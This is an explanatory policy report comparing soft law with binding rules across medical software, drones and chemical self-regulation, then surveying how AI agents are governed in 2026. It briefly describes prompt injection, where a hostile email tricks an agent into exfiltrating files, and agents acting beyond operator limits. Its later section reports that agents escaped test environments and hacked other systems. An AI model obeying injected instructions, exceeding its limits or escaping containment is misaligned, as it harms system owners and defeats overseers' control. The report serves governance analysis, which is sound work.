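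Nathan Cortez's *Regulating Disruptive Innovation* (2014), a reply to Wu based on the FDA's record with medical software, argues that a flexible first response can become a weak default that is hard to change. Firms get used to it, and officials have little reason to reconsider it until a tragedy or another massive failure forces them to. The FDA's 1989 software policy, which stayed a draft for sixteen years, fits this description well.

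Cortez contrasts the FDA with the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates American telecommunications. In 2005 the FCC published a policy statement with four principles for open access to the internet. In 2008 it tried to enforce them against the cable company Comcast for interfering with file-sharing traffic, but in April 2010 a federal appeals court ruled that the agency had not shown it had the authority to do so. The FCC adopted binding rules that December. Cortez recommends this sequence, in which a short period of informal warnings leads to enforceable law.

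The same court struck down the main rules in January 2014. The FCC wrote new ones in 2015, repealed them in 2017 and restored them in 2024, and another appeals court threw them out in January 2025. The FCC moved from advice to rules much faster than the FDA, but its rules were no more durable than advice because its legal authority was in doubt and its policy changed with each new administration.

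Binding rules can give companies more stability than guidance, but only if the rules survive in court and the next administration leaves them alone. Nielson (2023) points out that because American rulemaking is slow, companies can be more confident of recovering a long-term investment before the law changes. Guidance offers much less reassurance, as hospitals and start-ups found when the FDA replaced its 2022 reading of the law on decision-support software.

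Other critics of Wu think warnings are too strong. Brito (2014) describes them as completely unenforceable threats and notes that agencies often prefer informal pronouncements because these avoid White House review and other checks. The recipient of a threat may have no way to challenge it in court, as the volunteers of Texas EquuSearch found with the FAA's email. Cortez's complaint is nearly the opposite, but both can be right, because one firm may feel compelled to follow advice that another can ignore.

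### Why firms follow advice that does not bind them

Nicholas Parrillo, a law professor at Yale, studied this difference in *Federal Agency Guidance and the Power to Bind* by interviewing 135 people between September 2016 and July 2017. Nearly half worked in industry, about a quarter in federal agencies and most of the rest in campaign groups and unions. Their expertise covered eight fields of regulation, including medicines, aviation, banking and workplace safety. By various estimates, an agency's guidance runs to 20, 40 or 200 times as many pages as its regulations.

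Parrillo found that firms often feel overwhelming pressure to follow guidance. The need for approval can be enough by itself, because a company waiting for a licence loses sales, and arguing that the guidance is wrong would make the wait longer. Firms under continuous supervision in a complicated field, such as banks, will break some rule sooner or later, and they want the agency to trust their good faith when they do. Compliance officers add to the pressure from inside the firm, since good relations with the agency help their careers.

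Firms that need no approval and have no continuing relationship with an agency may still fear enforcement. Parrillo says this fear depends on the chance that the agency detects a departure from its guidance (*d*), the cost of the proceeding whatever its outcome (*c*), the chance of losing (*p*) and the sanction (*s*). A firm that ignores the guidance can therefore expect to lose *d* × (*c* + *p* × *s*).

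Suppose following the guidance costs $50,000, a proceeding costs $100,000, the firm has a 40% chance of losing, and the fine is $500,000. If the agency has a 50% chance of noticing that a large company has departed from the guidance, the company's expected loss is 0.5 × ($100,000 + 0.4 × $500,000), or $150,000, so it should follow the guidance. If a small firm has a 2% chance of being noticed, its expected loss is only $6,000. An applicant for approval, however, gives the agency the evidence itself, so *d*, the chance of being noticed, is close to 1.

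Parrillo finds that the pressure to follow guidance is weak in several areas: workplace safety outside large firms, the FTC's consumer protection work, consumer finance outside banks, and water pollution by dischargers without permits. Most firms in these areas need nothing from the agency and may never deal with it. In medical software, a manufacturer seeking clearance has strong reason to study the FDA's guidance, but the hobbyists who wrote insulin calculators had almost none.

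Parrillo thinks that officials usually don't intend to evade rulemaking procedures when they issue guidance, though critics often accuse them of it, because most of the pressure on firms to follow guidance comes from the laws that Congress wrote, such as those requiring approval. Agencies can also have good reasons to be rigid. If they let one firm depart from the guidance, its competitors will complain or ask for the same treatment. Parrillo recommends that agencies explain each departure in writing and then apply it to similar cases, which would gradually build a body of precedent. The FAA came close to this with its drone exemptions, when it began copying the reasoning of earlier approvals. The method takes staff time, which agencies often lack.

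Parrillo found his interviewees by asking well-connected people to suggest others, so his sample probably over-represents people who often deal with agencies. He also recorded how people described the pressure, but did not measure how many firms complied. Even so, his account suggests one way that guidance could unintentionally delay a rule. If the firms an agency deals with already follow its advice, officials gain little from spending years on a regulation. A rule would have the most effect on firms that ignore the advice, but officials hear from those firms least.

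### Responsible Care

A trade association that writes a code usually cannot withhold approvals or fine anyone. Responsible Care, a code for the American chemical industry, is an unusually well-studied example. The trade association adopted it in October 1989, five years after a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30 percent in 1980 to 14 percent in 1990. Most people did not distinguish between companies, so careful firms suffered for the conduct of careless ones.

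Every member had to adopt the code, which contained ten principles and more than 100 management practices. It required companies to keep reducing waste but did not specify by how much, so a firm could in principle comply by using less office paper. Each company assessed its own progress once a year, and its chief executive signed the result. The association had not expelled anyone for falling short, and a board member described its approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". This was partly because antitrust law limits how far competitors may punish one another.

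King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, tested whether the code reduced pollution. They used the toxic emissions reports that large American factories must send to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), covering 3,606 facilities owned by about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996. They weighted each chemical by its danger, based on how much a company may spill before it must report the accident. That limit is one pound for arsenic and 5,000 pounds for isopropyl alcohol, so a pound of arsenic counted 5,000 times as much. They then predicted each plant's emissions from its size and line of business, and compared its actual emissions with the prediction.

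The firms that joined were larger and better known than the others, and they polluted more than similar firms. Joining did not make them improve faster. In the simpler statistical models, members improved more slowly than non-members, but this gap was not statistically significant once the researchers allowed for fixed differences between firms, so they were cautious about claiming that the code did harm. The industry's total emissions fell by nearly half over the period, but most of the acceleration after 1990 came from non-members. King and Lenox suggest that the code may have drawn outsiders' attention to firms that had not joined. They also warn that a code can act as a smoke screen by making good and bad companies look alike.

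Firms choose whether to join, which makes it hard to compare members with non-members. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, in *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, addressed this by looking at a company's other plants. If local pressure forces Dow Chemical to clean up a plant in New Jersey, for example, joining the code becomes cheaper for the whole company, but that pressure doesn't directly affect a plant in Louisiana. Using such differences from 1988 to 2001, they estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9 percent relative to comparable plants outside the scheme. Pollution was falling by about 4 percent a year across all the plants, so the increase was equivalent to losing roughly four years of progress.

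The same researchers found a much better result for accidents. In *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013) estimate that membership prevented 2.99 accidents a year per 100 plants, a 69 percent reduction. A different method gave a smaller reduction of 0.66 accidents a year per 100 plants. One plausible reason membership worked better for accidents is that an explosion wrecks the company's own plant, while the harm from routine emissions falls mostly on its neighbours. A code that spreads good practice can help firms do what already benefits them, but it has much less effect when the benefit goes to others.

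The association responded to criticism by requiring outside certification from 2005. Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019), in *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, followed 821 plants from 1996 to 2010 and found no discernible effect of certification on emissions. Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2018), in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, examined 1,136 facilities over the same years and found no significant effect on accidents. These results make it unlikely that the lack of outside checks was the code's only problem, although certification may have had a modest effect that is hard to detect in such data.

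According to Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, effective codes also have a forum for revising the rules and outside pressure to discipline members, such as the threat of government regulation. American nuclear power operators faced such pressure. Their industry institute inspected members' plants and twice disclosed its assessments to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which ordered a shutdown in one case. Other industries may find this arrangement hard to copy because the institute had few members and regulation limited competition between them.

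Few AI codes have that kind of backing. Most of the AI soft-law programmes that Marchant and Gutierrez collected had no public enforcement mechanism. The remaining third may be little stronger, since a mechanism need not include a sanction. Responsible Care had annual reports signed by chief executives, which would arguably count as a mechanism, but they did little to reduce emissions. A code with no mechanism of its own may still have some effect if a customer, an insurer or a court relies on it.

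### How a voluntary precaution becomes a duty

Courts can give a voluntary standard legal force through negligence law. The starting point is *T.J. Hooper*, a case about tugs without working radios. The government had broadcast warnings before a storm in March 1928, and other tugs whose crews heard them took shelter. Only one towing company regularly supplied radios to its tugs, and crews elsewhere brought their own or did without.

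When the appeals court held the tugs' owner liable in 1932, Judge Learned Hand wrote that common practice is usually a fair guide to reasonable care, but that courts ultimately decide what care requires because "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in adopting new devices. Some precautions are so important that an entire industry's neglect of them is no excuse.

A published standard makes such a case easier to bring. An injured person can use it as evidence that a precaution existed, that people in the trade knew about it and that they thought it feasible. A firm that never adopted the standard may have to explain why. A standard can also help the defendant. King and Lenox note that a chemical company could use its membership of Responsible Care to argue that it had followed accepted practice. But under Hand's reasoning, a court can still find the standard too weak.

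A trade association that writes a voluntary code can also be held liable for it. In 2000 an appeals court in Washington State upheld a verdict against the National Spa and Pool Institute, a trade association, in a case brought over a diver who was paralysed. The institute's voluntary standard had approved that type of diving board for that type of pool. The risk of liability gives trade associations a reason to correct a standard when they learn it is unsafe, but it may also discourage some from writing one.

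Negligence law has limits as a substitute for rules. The radios were cheap, easy to get and plainly useful, but people often disagree about whether a precaution for a new technology works. Breaking a safety statute can by itself establish negligence in many American courts, but departing from a voluntary standard is normally only evidence for the jury to weigh. The claimant must also show that the missing precaution caused the harm. Many courts reject negligence claims for purely financial losses, and a contract may exclude liability altogether, as cloud providers' contracts did. Many courts also still judge doctors' care by their profession's own practice.

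Some scholars would still rely mostly on general law, because they think statutes written for one technology soon go out of date and protect established firms. Judges avoid these problems by deciding one case at a time, but they can't act until someone has been harmed. Tug owners waited four years after the storm for a ruling on radios.

### When advice gives way to a rule

The evidence supports the claims that soft law arrives sooner than rules and that firms often follow the advice of an agency they depend on. There is much less evidence that a code without sanctions will make firms protect other people at their own expense. Cortez's claim about delay is harder to test, because nobody can know what rule the FDA would have written if it had never drafted its software policy.

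The drone record complicates his argument. The FAA's 2007 policy notice caused an outcry that helped to bring about a general rule without a disaster. Congress also wrote much of the FDA's later advice on low-risk software into the 21st Century Cures Act. The difference may lie in who was dissatisfied. The FAA's notice forbade paid work, so businesses wanted a rule that would permit it. The FDA's 1989 draft left many software makers alone, so they had no reason to complain, and patients who might have benefited from a rule had probably never heard of the policy. This explanation fits both agencies, though two are too few to establish a pattern. It suggests that advice is most likely to become permanent when it suits the industry.

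Cortez recommends that agencies be less tentative with new technology. Besides using warnings only briefly, they can experiment with alternative ways of enforcing the law and with timing rules, which fix in advance when a measure starts, ends or comes up for review. For example, an agency worried about making a mistake could issue a binding rule that expires after five years. Cortez's later paper, *Digital Health and Regulatory Experimentation at the FDA*, describes the FDA's attempts to shift scrutiny from products to firms as important experiments. The firm-based pilot, Pre-Cert, at least ended with a published finding that the FDA needed new legislation, whereas the 1989 draft set no deadline for a decision.

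A deadline still depends on the agency to act. Congress set one for the FAA's proposal on long-distance drone flights, and the agency missed it by almost a year. An expiry date takes effect without any action, but how much pressure it creates for binding rules depends on what law remains afterwards. If the FDA's enforcement discretion for an app lapsed, the full device law would apply, and the app's maker would have a strong reason to ask for a workable rule. If guidance that only recommended precautions lapsed, firms would lose nothing by waiting.

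## What governs AI agents now?

Firms already use AI agents to write software, answer customers and place orders. Most official advice on running agents safely dates from 2026 and has no legal force, so the people who make and use agents are bound mainly by older laws on contracts, negligence, consumer protection and computer crime. A few newer laws apply to the developers of the most powerful models. These are the main instruments at the end of 2026.

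| Instrument | Does it bind? | Whom it covers | Cost of ignoring it |
|---|---|---|---|
| General law | Yes | Anyone who makes or uses an agent | Damages, fines or court orders |
| EU rules for general-purpose models | Yes | Developers who offer such models in the EU | Fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover, or €15 million if higher |
| EU rules for high-risk systems | Not until December 2027 or August 2028 | Makers and users of systems for listed purposes | Nothing yet |
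| State laws on frontier models | Yes | A few of the largest developers | In California, up to $1 million a violation |
| US government access before release | Formally voluntary | Leading developers | Possible export restrictions |
| Official guidance | No | Mostly organisations that build or use agents | No direct penalty |
| Connection protocols | Only technically | Software that connects through them | The connection may fail |
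| Model providers' usage terms | Yes, by contract | The provider's customers | Loss of access |
| Voluntary commitments | No | Companies that sign them | Bad publicity |

### Who answers for an agent's mistakes

The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a 1999 model law that nearly every American state has adopted, already provides that "electronic agents" can form a contract even if nobody reviewed what they did. A company whose purchasing agent orders 500 chairs instead of 50 would therefore struggle to cancel the order on the ground that no employee approved it. The act lets an individual undo some mistakes, but its drafters had in mind a shopper who mistypes a number on a seller's website. It is unclear whether this provision also covers a mistake by the shopper's own agent.

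In 2024, a Canadian tribunal held Air Canada liable after its chatbot misinformed a customer about bereavement fares. The airline had argued that the chatbot was a "separate legal entity". According to Frankfurt Kurnit's *Agentic AI Part II*, the tribunal reasoned that a company is responsible for the information on its website, whether it comes from a static page or a chatbot.

*If an AI Chatbot Misleads You, Who Is to Blame?* (Schneier on Security, 2026) argues that the law should treat an AI agent as the agent of whoever deploys it, just as a firm answers for a human agent who signs contracts in its name. It warns that if firms could blame faulty AI, they would have a reason to replace professionals with it. Willison (2026) quotes the essay on a German ruling that held Google liable for errors in its AI-written search summaries. The Canadian tribunal handles small claims, and its decisions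 do not bind other courts. The Canadian and German rulings both concerned false statements, which are easier to trace to a company than a long series of actions by several firms' software.

The company that sells a tool may also be liable. Derek Mobley, a job applicant, sued Workday, whose software screens applications for employers, alleging discrimination. In 2024 a federal judge in California let the case continue on the theory that Workday's tools could act as the employers' agent. The judge did not decide whether Workday had discriminated. The law firm Frankfurt Kurnit takes the ruling to suggest that a vendor can be directly liable, along with the company that uses its product.

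Since January 2026, a California statute has barred defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in their defense that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The claimant must still prove the case, including that the defendant's conduct caused the harm.

### Amazon and the shopping agent

Perplexity, an AI company, released a web browser called Comet in 2025 with an optional agent, the Assistant, that can shop for the user. According to the Ninth Circuit's *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc* (2026), the Assistant sends screenshots of the user's browser to Perplexity's servers, which return instructions for navigating the site. Amazon had told Perplexity that its AI products could not use the store. Perplexity chose not to identify the Assistant with a "user-agent string", a short label that software sends to a website. The label would have let Amazon block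 the Assistant.

Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the anti-hacking law that prosecutors had used against the Capital One hacker. Amazon won a preliminary injunction in March 2026, but the appeals court lifted the injunction on 4 August. The statute punishes "whoever" intentionally accesses a computer without authorization. The judges read "whoever" to mean a person, so the Assistant could not be the intruder. They also decided that the user, not Perplexity, had accessed Amazon's computers, because only the user's browser communicated with Amazon.

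Amazon argued that the Assistant acts autonomously on instructions from Perplexity's servers, so its conduct should count as Perplexity's. The judges thought this would stretch a law against hacking too far and might expose ordinary users to prosecution for helping Perplexity. They also found Amazon's evidence of harm weak. Amazon feared that the Assistant might pick a worse price or delivery method, but the shoppers had chosen to use it.

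The court stressed that it was not creating a new legal regime for agents. It left open whether Perplexity could be liable under other law, such as negligence, and whether a company with more control over its agent might "access" a website. Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) concludes that product design matters a great deal. An agent that runs in its developer's data centre and contacts a shop's servers directly could lead to a different legal result from one that works through the user's browser, even if both make the same purchase.

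On 18 August, Amazon asked the full court to rehear the case, according to Yona. MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports that the court turned down Amazon's latest request in September.

Amazon can still use its terms of service, which the court expressly left alone. Ropes & Gray points to hiQ, a company that collected data from LinkedIn profiles and won an important ruling under the anti-hacking law. hiQ later accepted a $500,000 judgment and a permanent injunction after a court found that it had broken LinkedIn's user agreement. As in early cloud computing, a contract that one side wrote may govern AI agents more than any statute does. But the contract binds only those who accepted it, so Amazon can most easily enforce its terms against its own customers, and it presumably wants to keep them.

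### Regulators with older powers

The FTC can use its consumer protection powers against agent makers without a new statute. In an inquiry that began in summer 2026, it subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI, reportedly seeking documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies, according to CBS News's *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (October 2026). It later demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. A subpoena obliges the recipient to answer but sets no standard for other firms. The inquiry may still change how companies behave. Axios's *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (October 2026) reports that Anthropic said the inquiry could bring significant costs and changes to how it designs its models.

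The FTC used its power over deceptive claims to pursue the melanoma apps. It can also act against unfair practices, even if the advertising was accurate, but it must then show harm that is substantial, not reasonably avoidable by consumers, and not outweighed by the benefits. An agent that empties a customer's account might meet that test, but consumer law is a less natural fit for one that damages a stranger's computer system.

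Bank supervisors have been more cautious about agents. In April 2026, the Federal Reserve and two other agencies replaced their 2011 guidance on model risk, the danger of losing money by relying on a faulty quantitative model. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) excludes generative and agentic AI in a footnote because they are "novel and rapidly evolving". It advises banks to use their own risk management and governance practices to determine the controls for these systems.

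The exclusion is practical because the guidance describes checking a model by comparing its output with what later happened. This works well for a model that predicts loan defaults but less well for an agent that does many different tasks. The supervisors also plan a formal request for information on banks' use of AI, including agents, according to The Financial Express' *US bank regulators ramp up scrutiny of AI use at financial companies* (2026). Such a request helps agencies decide whether to act but imposes no rules.

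The footnote matters less than it may seem, because the guidance does not bind banks even on the models it covers. Supervisors will not criticise a bank simply for departing from it, but they can still punish violations of law and unsafe or unsound practices. Capital One's regulator fined it over its cloud systems under guidelines older than the commercial cloud, so a bank whose agent misdirects payments should not expect the footnote to protect it.

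### The EU AI Act

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, and it entered into force in August 2024, before agents were in wide use. In *Regulating AI Agents*, Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) conclude that most agents are "AI systems" under the Act. However, most of the Act's duties apply only to "high-risk" systems. These include safety components of certain regulated products, as well as systems intended for listed uses, such as the administration of justice or access to education.

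An agent that can do many kinds of work has no single intended use, so its classification is often uncertain. Draft guidelines from May 2026 would treat a general-purpose system as high-risk unless its provider clearly excludes high-risk uses in the instructions, contracts and terms of service. A disclaimer would not be enough if the provider's other materials showed that such uses were feasible and foreseeable. The draft test is a stricter version of the intended-use test for medical software.

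The Act's duties also fit agents poorly. The maker of a high-risk system must design it so that people can understand it, override it and stop it safely. Gardhouse and colleagues doubt that this is feasible for agents that work faster than people can follow or take steps that nobody can reverse. Stopping an agent does not recover a payment it has already sent. They also criticise the Act for requiring the maker to design or specify oversight measures without clearly obliging the organisation using the agent to put complex ones in place.

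None of these high-risk duties apply yet. They were due to start in August 2026, but lawmakers postponed them, partly because the technical standards explaining how to meet them were late and are expected only in the last quarter of 2026. According to the Council of the EU's *Artificial Intelligence*, the duties will now start on 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for those built into products.

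The EU handled the general-purpose models behind most agents differently. Lawmakers added duties for the models' developers late in the negotiations, and the usual standards process was too slow to meet the deadline. The Act therefore provides for the Code of Practice, an explicit stopgap that developers can use to show they comply until a harmonised European standard exists. Signing is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign must find another way to show that it complies.

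More than a thousand people and organisations contributed to the Code over nine months, and the EU published it in July 2025. Late in the process, critics complained that large American developers had gained privileged access to the drafting. By the time Gardhouse and colleagues wrote, 24 developers had signed the Code, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, but Meta had refused.

The Code's safety chapter applies to the most capable models and deals with agents more directly than the Act does. Developers must test a model as part of a larger system, with tools and over sequences of actions, not just with single questions. They must assess the risks of losing control of the model, cyberattacks, mass-casualty weapons and harmful manipulation. If the risk is unacceptable, they must restrict the model or keep it off the market. But the Code lets them choose "appropriate" safeguards and does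 not specify emergency stops for agents.

Responsible Care, the chemical industry's code, also left much to its members' judgment, but no regulator backed it. The Commission's AI Office has had its full enforcement powers over general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. ComplexDiscovery notes that the delay to the high-risk rules did not change that date. These powers apply only to model developers. A shop that uses an agent to answer complaints has no duties under the Code.

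### State laws

American states have focused on the same small group of developers. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act took effect in January 2026. Developers that train models with very large amounts of computing power and have annual revenue above $500 million must publish and follow a safety framework. They must also report certain critical incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is imminent danger of death or serious injury. New York passed a similar law that takes effect in 2027 and sets a 72-hour reporting deadline.

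Whether these laws apply depends on a model's size and its developer's revenue. They cover an agent only if it runs on a large developer's model, and they place no duties on the business that gave the agent a password. Colorado tried to regulate businesses that use AI in decisions such as hiring and lending, but it postponed its 2024 law before its duties took effect.

In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order cannot itself repeal a state law, so developers must keep complying unless a court or Congress intervenes.

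### A licence in practice

No US federal statute requires developers to get a licence before releasing a model. In June 2026 an executive order called for a "voluntary framework" under which developers would give the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release, and disclaimed any licensing requirement. But on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI also limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) concludes that these steps amount to a licensing system in practice.

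Parrillo's research on guidance helps to explain why developers might comply with a voluntary framework, since the government can hold up their products and, with so few developers, would notice a refusal at once. The president's broad powers over exports give the threat of delay a firm legal basis. A 2018 statute grants those powers and exempts most decisions under it from the usual rules on public comment and judicial review, so a developer has fewer ways to object than Pirker had when the FAA fined him.

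The FAA's drone exemptions were also individual permissions, but the agency published them, so later applicants could copy the successful ones. In early November the administration was refusing to release information about its AI testing framework, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (November 2026), so smaller developers and customers cannot learn much from it. Outsiders also cannot tell whether officials test what a model does as an agent, or how they weigh that against its other risks.

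### Official advice on agents

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority published its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* in January 2026 and revised it in May. The framework is voluntary and mainly addresses organisations that deploy agents. It recommends that they decide in advance which tasks suit an agent, which tools and data it may use, and who is accountable for the results. It also recommends that a person approve important steps, such as large payments or permanent deletions. The framework warns that people who approve many requests may stop checking them properly, so adding approvals does not necessarily improve oversight.

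The same year, the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes countries (Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States) published a joint paper on adopting agentic services. According to *Deontic Policies for Runtime Governance of Agentic AI Systems* (Joshi, Finin and colleagues, 2026), the joint paper recommends checking an agent's permissions each time it acts, not just when it starts. Suppose an agent starts the day with permission to read customer files, and a hostile email later tricks it into sending them to an outsider. A check at the start of the day would miss this, but a check on each action could stop the agent from sending the files.

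The agencies also want a lasting record of what an agent did and on whose authority. Joshi and colleagues describe firms that gradually relax their confirmation requirements until a powerful system still has the controls of a cautious pilot project, without any one person having decided that it should.

A prototype by Joshi and colleagues checks each action, usually in under 10 milliseconds. It runs outside the language model, so the model cannot override it. Writing the rules is harder than checking actions against them. Joshi and colleagues observe that documents such as AIUC-1, the certification scheme for agents, and NIST's general framework for AI risk describe what an organisation should control but not how software should enforce it.

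NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, since renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), launched an initiative on standards for AI agents. Joshi and colleagues take this as a sign that such standards are still being written.

In October 2026 the centre and two US security agencies, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), published advice on incidents. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) contains ten voluntary practices, mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents. These organisations should give each agent only the access it needs, send its network traffic through a monitored gateway and build a way to stop it quickly. They should also expect agents to find and exploit security mistakes frequently. One of the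 practices is to notify the government, but the document does not require this.

The document defines a "control incident" as significant uninstructed action by an agent that breaks the limits its operator set. If an attacker hides an instruction in a web page and the agent obeys it, the agencies do not count the result as a control incident, because somebody instructed the agent. The victim may suffer the same damage either way, but the distinction is useful for prevention, since better filtering of web pages will not fix an agent that exceeds its limits without an attacker. The agencies have left a common severity score for future work, so for now each organisation must create its own.

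### Protocols and providers' terms

Private bodies have produced some of the most specific rules. The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit known for its list of common web security flaws, published a top ten for agentic applications in December 2025. The list starts with goal hijacking, in which an attacker redirects an agent, for example by prompt injection. Other entries include tool misuse, excessive privileges, poisoned memory, and failures that spread from one agent to another. The list is voluntary, but it gives buyers and security testers a common vocabulary.

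Agents also need a common way to connect to other software. Anthropic published the Model Context Protocol (MCP) in November 2024 so that developers could connect an agent to a calendar or database without writing a new connector for each one. In December 2025 it gave MCP to the Agentic AI Foundation, which it had set up with OpenAI and the payments company Block. That foundation operates under the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts open-source projects. The Linux Foundation also hosts Agent2Agent, a Google protocol that lets agents from different firms exchange messages. Neither protocol began as a formal standard like those of ISO or ASTM, but both can spread as Nvidia's CUDA did.

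Checking that a message is correctly formed does not show whether sending it was wise. The 2025 version of MCP's specification recommends that a person be able to reject an agent's use of a tool, but it also states that the protocol itself cannot enforce its security principles. Whether a person can reject a tool's use therefore depends on the company that built the agent.

A company has less control when its agents deal with other firms' agents. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report that the Australian government commissioned, distinguishes three settings: one organisation runs all the agents, several organisations share a platform with agreed rules, or agents meet on the open internet, where no central authority governs them. The organisation that deployed an agent has less control in each successive setting. On the open internet,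 a firm can shut down its own agent but depends on others to identify and stop theirs.

Model providers can enforce their rules by cutting off customers who break them. OpenAI's October 2025 policies forbid customers to automate high-stakes decisions in areas such as employment, credit and medicine without human review. In September 2025 Anthropic detected attackers, whom it judged to be a Chinese state-sponsored group, using its coding agent against about thirty organisations. It closed their accounts and informed the authorities. Anthropic could act quickly under its terms, but this did not prevent the harm, because the attackers had already got into a small number of the targets.

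These terms are much harder to enforce when a customer downloads a model and runs it privately, because the developer cannot see how the customer uses it or switch it off. A powerful buyer may also reject them, as the US government did in its purchasing clause for AI. The terms are also designed to protect the provider. Standard business contracts commonly cap the provider's liability at about a year's fees, much as cloud contracts do, so a customer whose agent causes a large loss usually bears most of it.

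### Whether companies keep their promises

In 2023, leading AI companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House on matters such as testing and security. Jennifer Wang and colleagues scored 16 companies on what they had publicly disclosed about keeping these commitments (*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, 2025). The average score was just over half of the available points, and OpenAI scored highest, at 83 percent. The companies scored lowest on securing model weights, the files that contain a trained model, with an average of 17 percent and 11 of the 16 scoring zero.

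A company that protected its weights well but published nothing about it would still get a zero, because the researchers counted only public evidence. However, a customer could not have told that company from one that left its weights unprotected, and a commitment that nobody can check is a poor basis for trusting a supplier.

*The 2025 AI Agent Index*, by Leon Staufer and colleagues, applies a similar test to 30 widely used agents. For 25 of them, the researchers found no published results from the developer's own safety tests, and for 23 they found no information about testing by outsiders. Of the 13 agents they judged to have the highest levels of autonomy, only four had any disclosed safety evaluation of the product as an agent. A developer may have tested the underlying model thoroughly, but those tests do not show how the model behaves once it can browse the web and make purchases.

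The index also bears on Amazon's complaint about Perplexity. Only seven of the 30 agents had published stable identifiers that would let a website recognise them, while six looked much like an ordinary browser to websites. Without a binding rule on identification, developers have a commercial reason not to identify their agents, because websites can block the ones they recognise. The index describes products as they were at the end of 2025, and some developers have probably disclosed more since.

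### Agents that left their test environments

In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both disclosed that AI agents had escaped test environments and hacked other systems. The agents were still being tested and no customer was involved, so usage terms and buyers' contracts did not apply. Regulators turned to their general powers and the AI Act.

By mid-October, the European Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic how they contain and test their models, according to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (October 2026). On 4 December, Reuters relayed a Bloomberg report that the Commission planned to open formal investigations as soon as that month. Some lawyers argue that the AI Act does not apply because it exempts research and testing before a product reaches the market. The exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, but its drafters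 were thinking of tests that a company chooses to run outside the laboratory and probably did not consider a test that leaves the laboratory without anyone's permission.

American law has similar gaps. The FTC's subpoenas concern consumer protection, but the owners of a hacked system may not be the AI company's customers. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act punishes intentional access, and a company whose agent broke out of a test may not have intended the access. California's reporting duty mostly covers incidents that involve death, injury or a serious risk of catastrophe, so it could exclude a break-in that only exposed data.

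The October practices from NIST and the security agencies fit these events more closely than any other American document. They are voluntary but could still matter in a negligence case. If an agent escapes in 2027 from a laboratory that had no monitored gateway, the victim's lawyers can point out that the government had recommended one. The laboratory could reply that the practices were new and that the agencies expected the details to change.

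## Which lessons from the three cases hold for AI agents?

Medical software, drones and cloud computing were each on the market for at least seven years before anyone published a formal standard for them. AI agents are much earlier in that period. The table's dates for medical software and drones are for the United States.

| | Medical software | Commercial drones | Cloud computing | AI agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
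| First commercial use | 1985 or earlier | Before 2007 | 2006 for rented servers | In wide use by 2025 |
| First interim instrument | FDA draft policy, 1989 | FAA policy notice, 2007 | Providers' standard contracts, from the start | Model providers' terms, from the start |
| First formal standard | American standard, 2001; IEC 62304, 2006 | ASTM design specification, 2014 | ISO/IEC 27018, 2014 | None yet |
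| First binding rule written for it | Rules for single product types; first general law in 2016 | Part 107, 2016 | Only for federal purchases (2022 act) | None for agents as a class; EU duties for the underlying models, 2025 |
| Instrument with the most effect | 1976 device law | 1958 aircraft law, later loosened by exemptions | Providers' contracts | So far, general law and providers' contracts |

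The last row is a judgement. Older statutes decided who could lawfully sell medical software or fly drones for money, but no statute licensed cloud providers, so their contracts mattered most. In this respect, agents are more like the cloud than like drones or medical software.

In all three cases, a formal standard came out before the first general binding rule, but it had little effect until someone with power over the makers accepted it. The EU has reversed this order for AI by imposing duties on the developers of general-purpose models before any harmonised standard existed.

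### Older law without one agency behind it

The three cases show that older general laws often govern a technology before it has its own standards. This also holds for AI agents, since courts already apply contract, discrimination and computer crime law to them. But the older laws on devices and aircraft were enforced by agencies with authority over the whole product. When the Therac-25 injured patients, the FDA knew which company to order to fix it.

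No such agency exists for AI agents. In the EU, national authorities will enforce the rules on high-risk systems, while the Commission's AI Office enforces those on general-purpose models. If one company makes both the model and the system, the AI Office enforces both sets of rules. A business that buys an agent from a firm using another company's model may therefore have to deal with two regulators. The AI Office is also understaffed. Gardhouse and colleagues report that it had 125 staff in late 2025, against a goal of 140, and offered senior technical staff base pay of $52,000 to $109,000. The UK's AI Security Institute offered $126,000 to $175,000.

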